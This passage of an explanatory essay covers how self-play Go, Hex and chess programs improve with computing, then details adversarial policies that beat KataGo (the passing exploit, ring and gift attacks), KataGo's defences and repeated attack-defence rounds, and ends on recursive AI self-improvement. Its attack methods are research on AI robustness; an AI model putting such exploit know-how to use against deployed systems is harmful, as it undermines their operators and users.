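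A user in lightvector's thread noticed one network that stood out with a rating above 13,250 after about 2,000 rating games. After 3,292 games, its rating had fallen to about 13,227. Such a drop is common when people pick the highest of many noisy estimates. lightvector saw no reason to change the rule, since the network was still among the strongest and very unlikely to be a bad choice.

KataGo's ratings use equal numbers of simulations because volunteers' computers vary widely in speed. This favors larger, slower networks. According to an estimate on KataGo's website, each doubling of speed adds around 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that runs at half the speed of another must be rated about that much higher to play equally well in the same amount of time.

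## How the gains shrink as training and computing grow

AlphaGo Zero improved throughout both of its training runs, but it gained far more in the early days than in the late ones. Three hours into the three-day run, it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which Silver and colleagues note had trained for several months. The 40-day run reached AlphaGo Master's level after about three weeks, according to Silver and Hassabis, and surpassed it over the remaining 19 days or so.

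The tournament ratings give a rough estimate of the slowdown. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and the network covered that distance in less than three weeks, averaging at least 53 points a day. Over the last 19 days it averaged about 17 points a day, finishing 327 points above Master. The estimate is rough because the programs had five seconds a move in the tournament, while DeepMind drew the learning curve from games at 0.4 seconds a move.

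Those last 19 days also slightly less than doubled the training time. A curve can flatten when plotted against days and still rise steadily with each doubling, which may be why people describe this one so differently. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) describes a long tail with minimal improvement. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver said DeepMind had seen "no sign of it slowing down", then added more cautiously that it was at least still improving.

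In October 2017 someone asked Silver why DeepMind had stopped training after 40 days. He answered that it was a question of people, resources and priorities, and that if the run had lasted three months, people would wonder about six. The end of the curve therefore doesn't show that the gains had reached a ceiling.

### Four reasons a learning curve can flatten

A curve like AlphaGo Zero's can flatten for at least four reasons, and each has its own test:

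- The network may be too small to hold more knowledge. In that case, a larger network trained on the same games should play better.
- The search may add too little. The network has nothing left to learn from the search once the two agree on the moves. A longer search during self-play should then help.
- The training settings may be holding the program back, for example by reusing old positions too often. The same network should then get further with other settings.
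- The program may be close to perfect play. A perfect opponent could confirm this, and no change to the training would help much.

When DeepMind moved from 20 to 40 residual blocks, it also lengthened the training run to 40 days. It published no 40-day run of the 20-block network, so its results don't show whether the smaller network could have kept improving with more training.

Search added 2,130 points to the rating of AlphaGo Zero's finished network, compared with 1,373 in the 2016 program, so it had not become less useful as the network got stronger. But this doesn't show how much of the search's advantage the next network could still learn. Thomas Anthony, who co-developed Expert Iteration, asked the AlphaGo team whether that advantage shrinks during training, and their reply did not settle the question.

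Nobody has a perfect Go player to test AlphaGo against, but the share of games each colour wins gives indirect evidence of how close it came to perfect play. Between two perfect players, the same colour would win every game. Schrittwieser said in 2017 that White won only about 55% of the time in DeepMind's experiments. That suggests AlphaGo was still well short of perfect play, although he didn't say which games he had counted, and random moves in training games would also even out the results.

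### Hex: 500 points for each tenfold increase

Small games allow cleaner tests because a researcher can train many networks with little computing and compare them with a perfect player. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the largest size on which an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly.

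Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, ranging from a single layer with one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and used about 700 million games to rate them, with the rating for perfect play set at zero. The training took only about 500 hours on graphics processors.

Each network's playing strength follows an S-shaped curve, starting at random play, rising, and then levelling off. Jones took the best result from any network at each amount of computing. These best results kept improving after the individual curves had flattened and stopped only at perfect play, so a single network's plateau is weak evidence of a limit to the method.

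On the rising part of the frontier, the rating follows a simple rule, where C is the computing used for training:

rating = 500 × log₁₀(C) + a constant that depends on the board size

Increasing the training computing tenfold adds 500 Elo points, and doubling it adds about 150. By the Elo formula, a program trained with twice its opponent's computing wins about 70% of games.

Jones rounds this to two thirds and notes that a simple contest gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. The contest fits less well for bigger differences, since a player with ten times as many draws wins 91% of the time, while a 500-point gap means winning 95%. Jones doesn't claim that Hex programs work this way.

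Perfect play takes about seven times as much computing for each step up in board size. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones's program reaches it in just under three hours on one graphics card. Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

The programs in the main experiment used 64 search simulations a move, both in training and in the test games. Jones then varied the search in the test games from one simulation to 512. He found that with ten times as much training, a program could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a program that needed 300 simulations a move would need only about 20 after ten times the training.

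Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computing than gaining it through training, because search needs to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions. But training is done once, while a longer search uses extra computing on every move of every game. More training can replace search only until the search is down to one simulation.

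### Connect Four and Pentago: a shallower slope

The slope of 500 points is specific to Hex. Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They used small networks with hidden layers of 4 to 256 units, 300 simulations a move and 10,000 training steps. They trained each configuration six times from different random starting weights, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

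Instead of ratings, their laws use a strength γ, defined so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ), so a power law in strength is a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of computing. With N for the number of weights in the network and C for the computing spent on self-play, they found nearly the same laws in both games:

| What grows | Fitted law | Effect of a tenfold increase |
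|---|---|---|
| Network size, with ample training | γ ∝ N^0.88 (Pentago: 0.87) | about 350 points |
| Computing, with the best network size for it | γ ∝ C^0.55 | 220 points |

The two laws together determine how large the network should be. If strength grows as N^0.88 and as C^0.55, then N has to grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63. With ten times the computing, the network should therefore be about four times as large, and the rest of the increase should go into more training. Neumann and Gros found that the best network sizes in their experiments followed this prediction closely.

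Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3 for computing, more than twice what Neumann and Gros found. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they suggest the difference may come from the games themselves or from Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider. Because the exponents from these small games differ so much, there is no good way to guess the exponent for Go.

The curves in both games eventually flattened, which Neumann and Gros attributed to the agents approaching perfect play. The Connect Four agents on the flat part of the curve were within ten Elo points of a program that plays perfectly. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times as much search and having it play its early moves from a four-terabyte database of perfect play. The largest agents came close to that opponent's level. They also checked that the Connect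 Four agents hadn't merely learned to beat one another. When they rated the agents only from games against variously weakened versions of the perfect program, the law was almost the same.

Neumann and Gros then compared AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with the law for network size. Both networks are far smaller than the optimal size under the law for the computing DeepMind used. If the law held for Go, networks up to a hundred times larger could have reached a higher rating in the same training time. In their own experiments, the most efficient runs stopped while the network was still improving considerably, so Neumann and Gros interpreted the long tail of AlphaGo Zero's curve as a sign that its network was too small.

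This makes network size a plausible cause of the flattening, but Neumann and Gros acknowledge that the explanation extrapolates from small games and a different kind of network. DeepMind also had a good reason to prefer a smaller network, which allows more simulations in the same thinking time. In one of Neumann and Gros's tests, where each Connect Four agent got the same amount of computing per move, larger networks helped only up to a point, because the largest ones could run very few simulations.

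### When a larger network plays worse

A larger network can even weaken a program. In a later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained agents for checkers and for Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits. In both games, strength first rose with network size, then fell. Reaching perfect play can't explain the fall, because Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

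Their explanation starts from how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common position occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. This pattern, best known from word counts, is called Zipf's law. The agents judged common positions most accurately, even though most of these come early in the game and are the hardest to work out by calculation.

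A simplified example shows why this might shrink the gains. Suppose a game has 1,000 positions whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and a program learns them one at a time, starting with the most common.

- The first 10 positions account for 39% of all the positions that come up in play.
- The next 90 account for 30%.
- The next 900 account for 31%.

After the first ten positions, each tenfold increase in the number learned covers about the same additional share of play. Real networks apply what they learn about one position to similar ones, rather than learning positions one at a time. In line with this, Neumann and Gros found that the error rises smoothly from common to rare positions, without a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned ones.

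In Oware and checkers, many different games lead to the same small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common even though they matter little strategically. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks evaluated these endings more accurately and the more important early positions less accurately. So even a large enough network can use its capacity badly if its training data emphasises the wrong positions.

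### What a constant gain costs

If the Hex rule held all the way up, someone could build a chain of programs by rerunning the method from scratch, as in procedure (c), with ten times the computing each time:

| Generation | Computing | Rating | Expected score against predecessor | Points per extra unit of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 500 | 95% | 56 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 95% | 5.6 |
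| 4 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 95% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 0.056 |

Every generation in this chain beats the last by the same margin, but the fifth takes ten times as much computing as the fourth. Match results alone don't reflect that increase. With the slope from Connect Four and Pentago, each generation would score 78% against the previous one, instead of 95%, for the same increase in computing.

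The same arithmetic applies within a single long run. If every game takes the same amount of computing, going from one million training games to two million adds 150 points at the Hex rate. After the 106 million games of KataGo's public run, another million would add about two. The gain per game therefore shrinks as the run goes on, even though each doubling of the total adds the same number of points.

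### Long runs in Go

The large open Go projects test this rule less cleanly than the small games do, because they changed their methods and network sizes as they went. ELF OpenGo trained for about two weeks on a very large number of processors. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, and Wu estimates that it used about 50 times less computing. KataGo won 246 and 254 games in two 400-game matches, which puts it 80 to 100 Elo points ahead of ELF OpenGo, with a margin of error of nearly 40.

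At the Hex rate, using 50 times as much computing adds about 850 points. By that measure, Wu's changes to the network, the search and the training targets added as much strength as a fiftyfold increase in ELF's computing would have. ELF therefore finished far below the strength its computing could have produced, so its final level can't be used to estimate where self-play stops improving.

KataGo itself kept improving with more computing. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the version that passed ELF had used 513 days of training on a V100, a type of graphics processor made for data centers, and the newest networks in 2022 had used the equivalent of more than 15,000. (The same paper says KataGo's changes improved its efficiency over ELF and similar programs by several orders of magnitude, but Wu's own factor of 50 is less than two.)

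That is about 29 times as much computing, which would add roughly 730 points at the Hex rate and 320 at the Connect Four rate. It is hard to tell from KataGo's public ratings which estimate is closer, since the ratings may be inflated and they favor larger networks.

The matches Uberdude collected against the fixed ELF network also show how fast Leela Zero improved. It gained almost six points a day on ELF between 4 May and 20 May 2018, and three a day from then until 29 July. Its gain up to 25 August was less than one point a day when measured from the network tested on 29 July, but about three and a half when measured from the larger network tested on 30 July.

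If the August network also had the larger design, the second figure is the fairer one, and the smaller network's limits may partly explain the earlier slowdown. It is hard to be sure from a handful of matches, especially since Leela Zero also learned from ELF's games. Leela Zero kept improving, and when Wu tested networks from several years of its training, the last several were well above ELF's level. KataGo still learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

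Tournament results are better evidence of Leela Chess Zero's level than of its rate of improvement. Doggers (2020), in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, reported that by April 2020 it had reached the final of the Computer Chess Championship against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. Its rating chart is a poor guide to how fast it improved, because random errors can outweigh the real gains, as Borrmann's simulation showed. A flat stretch in such a chart might be a real plateau or slow progress hidden by noise.

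### A chess run that leveled off

Braun's chess study of September 2026 looked specifically for late gains. His program trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, at a rental cost of $43.20, and played 3.25 million games against itself. Braun then tested three checkpoints from late in training against Stockfish, with 100 games for each result:

| Checkpoint | Rating with 64 searches a move | Rating with 400 searches a move |
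|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2,331 | 2,710 |
| 960 | 2,335 | 2,714 |
| 1020 | 2,347 | 2,658 |

The rating rose by 16 points with 64 searches and fell by 52 with 400. Neither change means much by itself, because each rating has a standard error of nearly 30 points if we treat the games as independent. In a separate test, Braun continued training for 9.2 hours and rated the program 28 times. The average of the last 14 ratings was only three points higher than the average of the first 14.

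These results look like a plateau, but the 9.2-hour test was too short to distinguish one from a curve that still rises slowly with every doubling of training. The midpoints of the test's two halves are less than five hours apart, which is at most about 8% more training after the first 60 hours. At the Hex rate, that would add about 17 points, more than the three points seen here.

Braun expects further training to add tens of points at most. The strongest Stockfish setting on his scale is still roughly 400 points ahead, and he thinks closing that gap would probably take a change in method. He suggests a larger network, more search during self-play, less reuse of each position, and a larger store of past games.

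His experiments give some evidence about these causes. Switching from a small network to a medium one worked repeatedly, but when he continued with a still larger network, it only matched the medium one. He had set the larger network's weights so that it initially made exactly the same predictions as the medium one, which may have kept its play similar. Its further training was also limited, so the result doesn't rule out that a larger network would help with more training.

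In one test with a frozen network, a search of 600 simulations chose the same best move as a search of 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. More search during self-play could still give the network better targets, but it would leave computing time for fewer games.

More search also made the finished program stronger, but by less each time:

| Searches a move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Draws in the 100 games |
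|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 24 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 56 |

Here even the gain per tenfold increase shrinks, unlike in the Hex rule for training. Part of the decline at the bottom occurs because Braun's longer searches explored several lines at once and so chose some of them with less information. The gains come from searching longer with a fixed network, so they don't show what training with longer searches would achieve.

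Braun's results are mixed on whether search helps a strong network less than a weak one. Going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 gained 137 points for the full network and 176 for one about 13 times smaller, but the difference is well within the margin of error. In an earlier experiment, the stronger of two networks increased its lead from 176 points at 25 searches each to 258 at 250.

### Silver's prediction

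In the 2020 interview, Silver argued that a system able to correct its own errors can keep improving indefinitely, and he supported this with a testable prediction. If someone reran AlphaZero with more computing than was available at the time, he said, the new system would beat the previous one 100–0. Another rerun a couple of years later would beat that one 100–0, and this would continue for at least the rest of his life. His prediction describes procedure (c), repeated with more computing each time.

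To have an even chance of beating an opponent 100–0, a program has to win each game with a probability of 99.3%, which requires a lead of about 860 Elo points. Gaining that lead takes about 50 times as much computing at the Hex rate, and more than 8,000 times as much at the Connect Four rate. If the available computing only doubled every two years, a new program built every two years would score about 70% against the last one at the Hex rate.

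DeepMind's own rerun of AlphaGo Zero suggests that one such step is just about possible in Go. The 40-day run played about six times as many games as the three-day run with a network twice as deep, so its self-play took roughly 12 times as much computing. The three-day program beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, so it was probably at least 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The 40-day program was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which puts it at most about 850 points above the three-day program. With an 850-point lead, it would have a slightly less than even chance of winning 100–0. This estimate is generous because 600 points is the low end for the three-day program, and it is rough because the match and the tournament used different thinking times.

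Repeating the step for decades is much harder. Twenty reruns over 40 years, each with 12 times the computing of the last, would multiply the computing by about 10^21. At 50 times per step, the factor would be about 10^34. The prediction could hold for longer if better methods contributed some of the improvement, as they did for KataGo, but Silver's version keeps the AlphaZero algorithm and changes only the computing.

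Fridman objected that the game itself would set a ceiling. Silver replied that Go has about 10^170 positions, so no computer built from the 10^80 atoms in the universe could reach that ceiling. That is a good argument against storing the right move for every position, but a network can play perfectly, or nearly so, without doing that. Each of the 81 points on a 9 × 9 Hex board is empty or holds one player's piece, which allows up to 3^81 arrangements, or about 4 × 10^38. Jones still matched perfect play on that board after three hours of training.

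By Jones's rule, each step up in board size takes seven times as much computing, so perfect play on a 19 × 19 Hex board would take about 280 million times as much as on 9 × 9. That is nearly 100,000 years on one of Jones's graphics cards, or about a year on 100,000 of them. This suggests that the number of positions alone doesn't put perfect play out of reach. But extending a rule from seven small boards to one ten sizes larger is speculative, and Go may be much harder than Hex.

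The run of 100–0 scores would also have to end before either program played perfectly. If the programs alternate colours, the older one has the theoretically winning colour in 50 of the 100 games, and it needs to win only one of them to prevent a 100–0 score.

In chess, draws make the prediction much less plausible. A stronger successor could keep winning matches against its predecessor for a long time, but a single draw would rule out a 100–0 score. Silver was discussing Go with Fridman when he made the prediction, but Doggers applied it to the AlphaZero that had beaten Stockfish. In that match, which DeepMind reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, lost none and drew 72. Its score was 64%, a gap of only 100 Elo points, though people described it as a crushing victory. Braun's table also shows draws rising from 18 games in 100 with short searches to 56 with the longest.

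## Weaknesses that self-play leaves, and training against an attacker

In October 2017, someone asked the AlphaGo team whether the program might need human help to get past its weaknesses. Silver replied that DeepMind had never guided AlphaGo to fix a specific weakness. He said that perfect play is out of reach, "so there will always be weaknesses", but that the team relied on learning methods that corrected them without help. According to Silver, the program only had to explore enough to avoid getting stuck.

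Silver had some evidence for this. Before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo sometimes misjudged the board for many moves in a row, which the team called "delusions". He said the team eventually got rid of them by using less human knowledge and relying more on what the program learned from its own games, although adding more Go knowledge had been a tempting fix.

He also described self-play as already somewhat adversarial, because each version is trained to find an "anti-strategy" to the one before. But in AlphaGo Zero's training games both players use the same network, so they have the same blind spots. An opponent trained only to find those blind spots is a harder test. DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo, but anyone can download KataGo and train an opponent against it.

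### How the attacker learned

Wang, Gleave and colleagues used procedure (a) in its purest form in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained adversarial policies, which are programs that learn to beat one particular opponent by finding its weaknesses, against a frozen KataGo.

The attacker started from random weights, with a much smaller network than KataGo's (6 blocks against 40). It trained much as KataGo does, with three changes:

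- It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
- Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could get the network's output for any position but could not read its weights.
- Its opponents became harder in steps. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo without search and moved on when it won more than half its games. Later it had to win 75% before KataGo got more simulations.

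The steps gave the attacker games it could win, since a random player would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo.

The change to the search makes the attacker look for positions where its opponent is likely to make a mistake. In the earlier example, White's network gave a mistake a probability of 0.95 and the better reply 0.05, and an ordinary search steered Black away from the position. The attacker's search instead assumes that White chooses moves with those probabilities. The mistake is worth +0.8 to Black and the better reply −0.4, so an attacker playing Black expects 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.74 and heads for the position.

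The first successful attacker beat KataGo by exploiting the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, which was far ahead by human standards, passed. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, those stones prevented the territory from counting, so the attacker passed too and won. After only about 20 days of training on a V100 graphics processor, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

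Wang, Gleave and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker that they trained against this patched version found a more serious weakness.

### The ring

Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. A large group is usually safe because it encloses enough empty space that the opponent can't fill it all.

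The new attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

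The attacker ran 600 simulations a move in the test games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues gave KataGo anything from no search to 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer:

| KataGo's simulations a move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but even the longest searches left it losing most of its games. (With only 50 games, the last two figures have margins of error of more than ten percentage points.)

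By the Elo formula, a win rate of 97.3% puts the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. But the attacker plays Go badly, and even novices could beat it when the team put it on a public server for a month. Strength is not transitive here, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

This attacker would easily have passed AlphaGo Zero's gate, and the next program in the chain would then have needed to beat only a player that amateurs can beat. Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to become rarer among strong players. This result doesn't quite contradict them, because the attacker is weak against almost everyone else.

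Training the attacker took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the team's estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker trained on less than 2% as many games, about 1 million compared with KataGo's 57 million, but the later games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so much. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

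### Other programs, and people

The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. These win rates are low, but a player that weak should win almost no games against either program.

People were better than the attacking program at using the method against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and Tencent's FineArt in the same way.

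Several separately trained programs have the weakness, so it is unlikely to be a bug in KataGo. It went unnoticed for years while professionals used KataGo to study the game.

### Why self-play misses it

If the network that both players use wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither player has a reason to attack or defend it. Even when a ring appears, its owner may win because the opponent never tries to capture it. The game record then supports the network's wrong estimate, so training doesn't correct it.

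Random exploration is unlikely to help, because the attack needs a long series of odd moves. If it took ten such moves, and the network played each one time in 20, all ten would occur by chance in about one game in 10 trillion.

Search can miss the danger as well, because it depends on the same network. Suppose the network rates a doomed position at +0.98, and only 40 of 4,096 simulations reach the capture, which counts as −1. The average across all simulations is still about +0.96. A longer search reaches the capture more often, which is consistent with the attacker's win rate falling as KataGo searches more.

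This exposes a gap in Thomas Anthony's explanation of why search keeps self-play stable. He argues that an opponent who leaves the familiar positions usually falls hopelessly behind. KataGo does estimate that the attacker is far behind, but the network that produces this estimate also misjudges the ring, so KataGo's lead can disappear in one move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect self-play for a similar reason. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and approach may have little incentive to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works except on rings. They accept that the fault could lie with neural networks in general, but their experiments with defences help narrow down the cause.

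### KataGo's countermeasures

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which an attacker was already building a ring. As players found other versions of the attack, he added more positions, until a few tenths of a percent of the games started from them.

This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations a move. That supports the view that KataGo had seen too few rings, since it learned to handle this attack once such positions came up in training.

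The protection didn't extend to new versions of the attack. Each time KataGo improved its defence, researchers trained an existing attacker further against the new network and it began to win again:

| KataGo network | Attacker's new training (V100 days) | Wins at 4,096 simulations | Wins against longer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
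| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The May 2023 result is from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and the two later ones are from Tseng and colleagues. The newest attacker, which builds an unusually large ring, also did better than the previous one against the December 2023 network, so the last row doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the previous attacker had settled by chance on a narrow version of the trick that was hard to improve.

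*Beyond the Board* (2024) also describes a "gift attack", which has nothing to do with rings. Researchers found it by training an early version of the attacker, from before it had learned to use rings, against the December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, as if it could capture one back. The rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life.

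The gift attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations a move, but it was much less effective above about 1,000. Pelrine could copy it only when KataGo played without search, but with the large-ring attack he beat the same network at 4,096 simulations on his third try.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. The gift attack then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 simulations, and the December ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 simulations. KataGo can therefore learn to stop a specific attack quite reliably, but the large ring attack, which it had not trained on, still won three games out of four.

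That was also the last KataGo network in these tests. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began to release the same month. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cited the original 97% win rate as its example of the problem, without testing newer networks. KataGo has kept training since then, so these results don't show how well its 2026 networks would resist a new attacker.

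### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu used the ring positions sparingly because he wanted to preserve KataGo's normal play. Tseng and colleagues tried a stronger defence that repeats procedure (a) for both the defender and the attacker. In each round, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it.

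They started from the June 2022 KataGo network and the original ring attacker. The last column gives the longest search the attacker faced in training, in simulations per move. The attacker normally had to win at least 75% of its games before the defender could search longer.

| Round | Defender's training (V100 days) | Attacker's training (V100 days) | Longest search faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
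| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker when it used 256 simulations. It also kept beating earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every round. The attackers also kept beating earlier defenders. Neither side cycled between strategies, and a rating based on all past opponents would have shown both improving.

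Even so, the final attacker won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 simulations, and 42% at 65,536. Every attacker used a ring, but one put a very large group inside it and the last one put a small diamond there. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but the defender seems to have learned to stop particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general.

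An attacker's failure is weak evidence that the defender is safe. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 rarely won once the defender used 16 or more simulations, but the attacker from round 9 beat all the earlier defenders, even at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had become stuck refining a poor version of the trick.

They also trained two attackers that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. When the final defender used 512 simulations, one attacker won 81% of games against it and the other won 91%. At 4,096 simulations, they won only 4% and 5%. The defence therefore made attacks harder when the defender searched for longer, but the attacker from round 9 shows that they were still possible.

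The training also made the defender somewhat weaker in normal play. It lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo network at 4,096 simulations, a difference of a little over 100 Elo points.

### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the network's design might cause the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of points to evaluate the board. It may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, but that rule may fail on larger groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

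Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, which took 563 V100 days. With long searches it reached about the level of top human players. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations. An attacker trained for 409 more V100 days won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 simulations.

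The transformer made the same kind of mistake even on a small board. With 512 simulations, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning an 11 × 11 position that was won for Black. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 simulations, it judged the original position correctly.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the transformer at different stages of its training, alongside a convolutional network trained the same way. As both networks became stronger in normal play, the original attacker beat them more often. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's hope that the learning method would correct its own weaknesses, because more self-play made this weakness worse, at least up to the strength these networks reached.

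The experiment makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. It doesn't prove that self-play is responsible, because both networks learned by the same general method. Tseng and colleagues suggest training a varied population of players, which might discover tricks like the ring and learn to avoid them, but they did not test this on Go.

The transformer's loss to the professional Ryan Li in a normal game points to a more ordinary weakness of self-play. The transformer misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, and Wu fixed it by adding positions from that opening to the training games. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games now start from positions that self-play would rarely reach, a kind of human guidance that DeepMind avoided.

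### Normal strength and the cost of an attack

These programs are still far stronger than people in normal games. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the final defender from the nine rounds, using 4,096 simulations a move, would rate 5,017 on a scale for professional players. The highest rating a human had reached on that scale by then was 3,877. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would win about one game in 700 against the defender.

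Finding an attack also takes a lot of computing. Over the nine rounds, the attackers needed 18 times as much training as the defenders. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks on the defended programs were harder to find than the original one. An attacker also needs a frozen opponent that it can play and query without limit. A program that kept learning during the attack might be much harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

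But only the first person to find the trick has to do that work. Pelrine learned it from game records alone and used it to beat the transformer when it ran 65,536 simulations a move. Playing strength is a poor guide to how hard such an attack is to find. The original attacker took only about a tenth as much compute to train as the KataGo network it beat, according to Tseng and colleagues' later estimate of KataGo's training compute.

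A program can have a high rating and still be weak to the ring, because the rating predicts its results only against opponents like those it has already played. The attacks show how badly it can do against an opponent that prepares specifically for it. If the program played perfectly, the attacker could never win with the colour the rules put at a disadvantage. The attacks therefore show that KataGo is still some way from perfect play, even where its rating has almost stopped rising.

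Results from small boards fit this explanation. Wu considers 8 × 8 Go close to solved, and KataGo has learned most of the best openings. On 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 boards, the attackers won only games that looked like ordinary Go, probably because the compensation points favoured Black. Their special tricks began to work at 11 × 11, and some attackers needed boards as large as 15 × 15.

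## What the game results show about AI self-improvement

Training made AlphaGo Zero better at Go but not at training itself. People chose everything about the system except the network's weights, which were learned. A network with an Elo rating of 5,185 is no more useful for designing its successor than a random one, so the program's progress did not speed up DeepMind's research.

In recursive self-improvement, a system also gets better at making further improvements. AlphaGo Zero does this to a small extent, because a stronger network guides a stronger search, which produces better training examples for the next network. But many of the largest gains came from people changing the method, as DeepMind did when it redesigned the network and Wu did with KataGo.

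Whether AlphaGo Zero counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describe how differently people use the term (METR, 2026). Some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, which would include AlphaGo Zero. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for systems that improve entirely on their own.

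In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems could cause what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run is a rough small-scale comparison, because nobody improved the method during it. Its gains shrank from at least 53 rating points a day to about 17.

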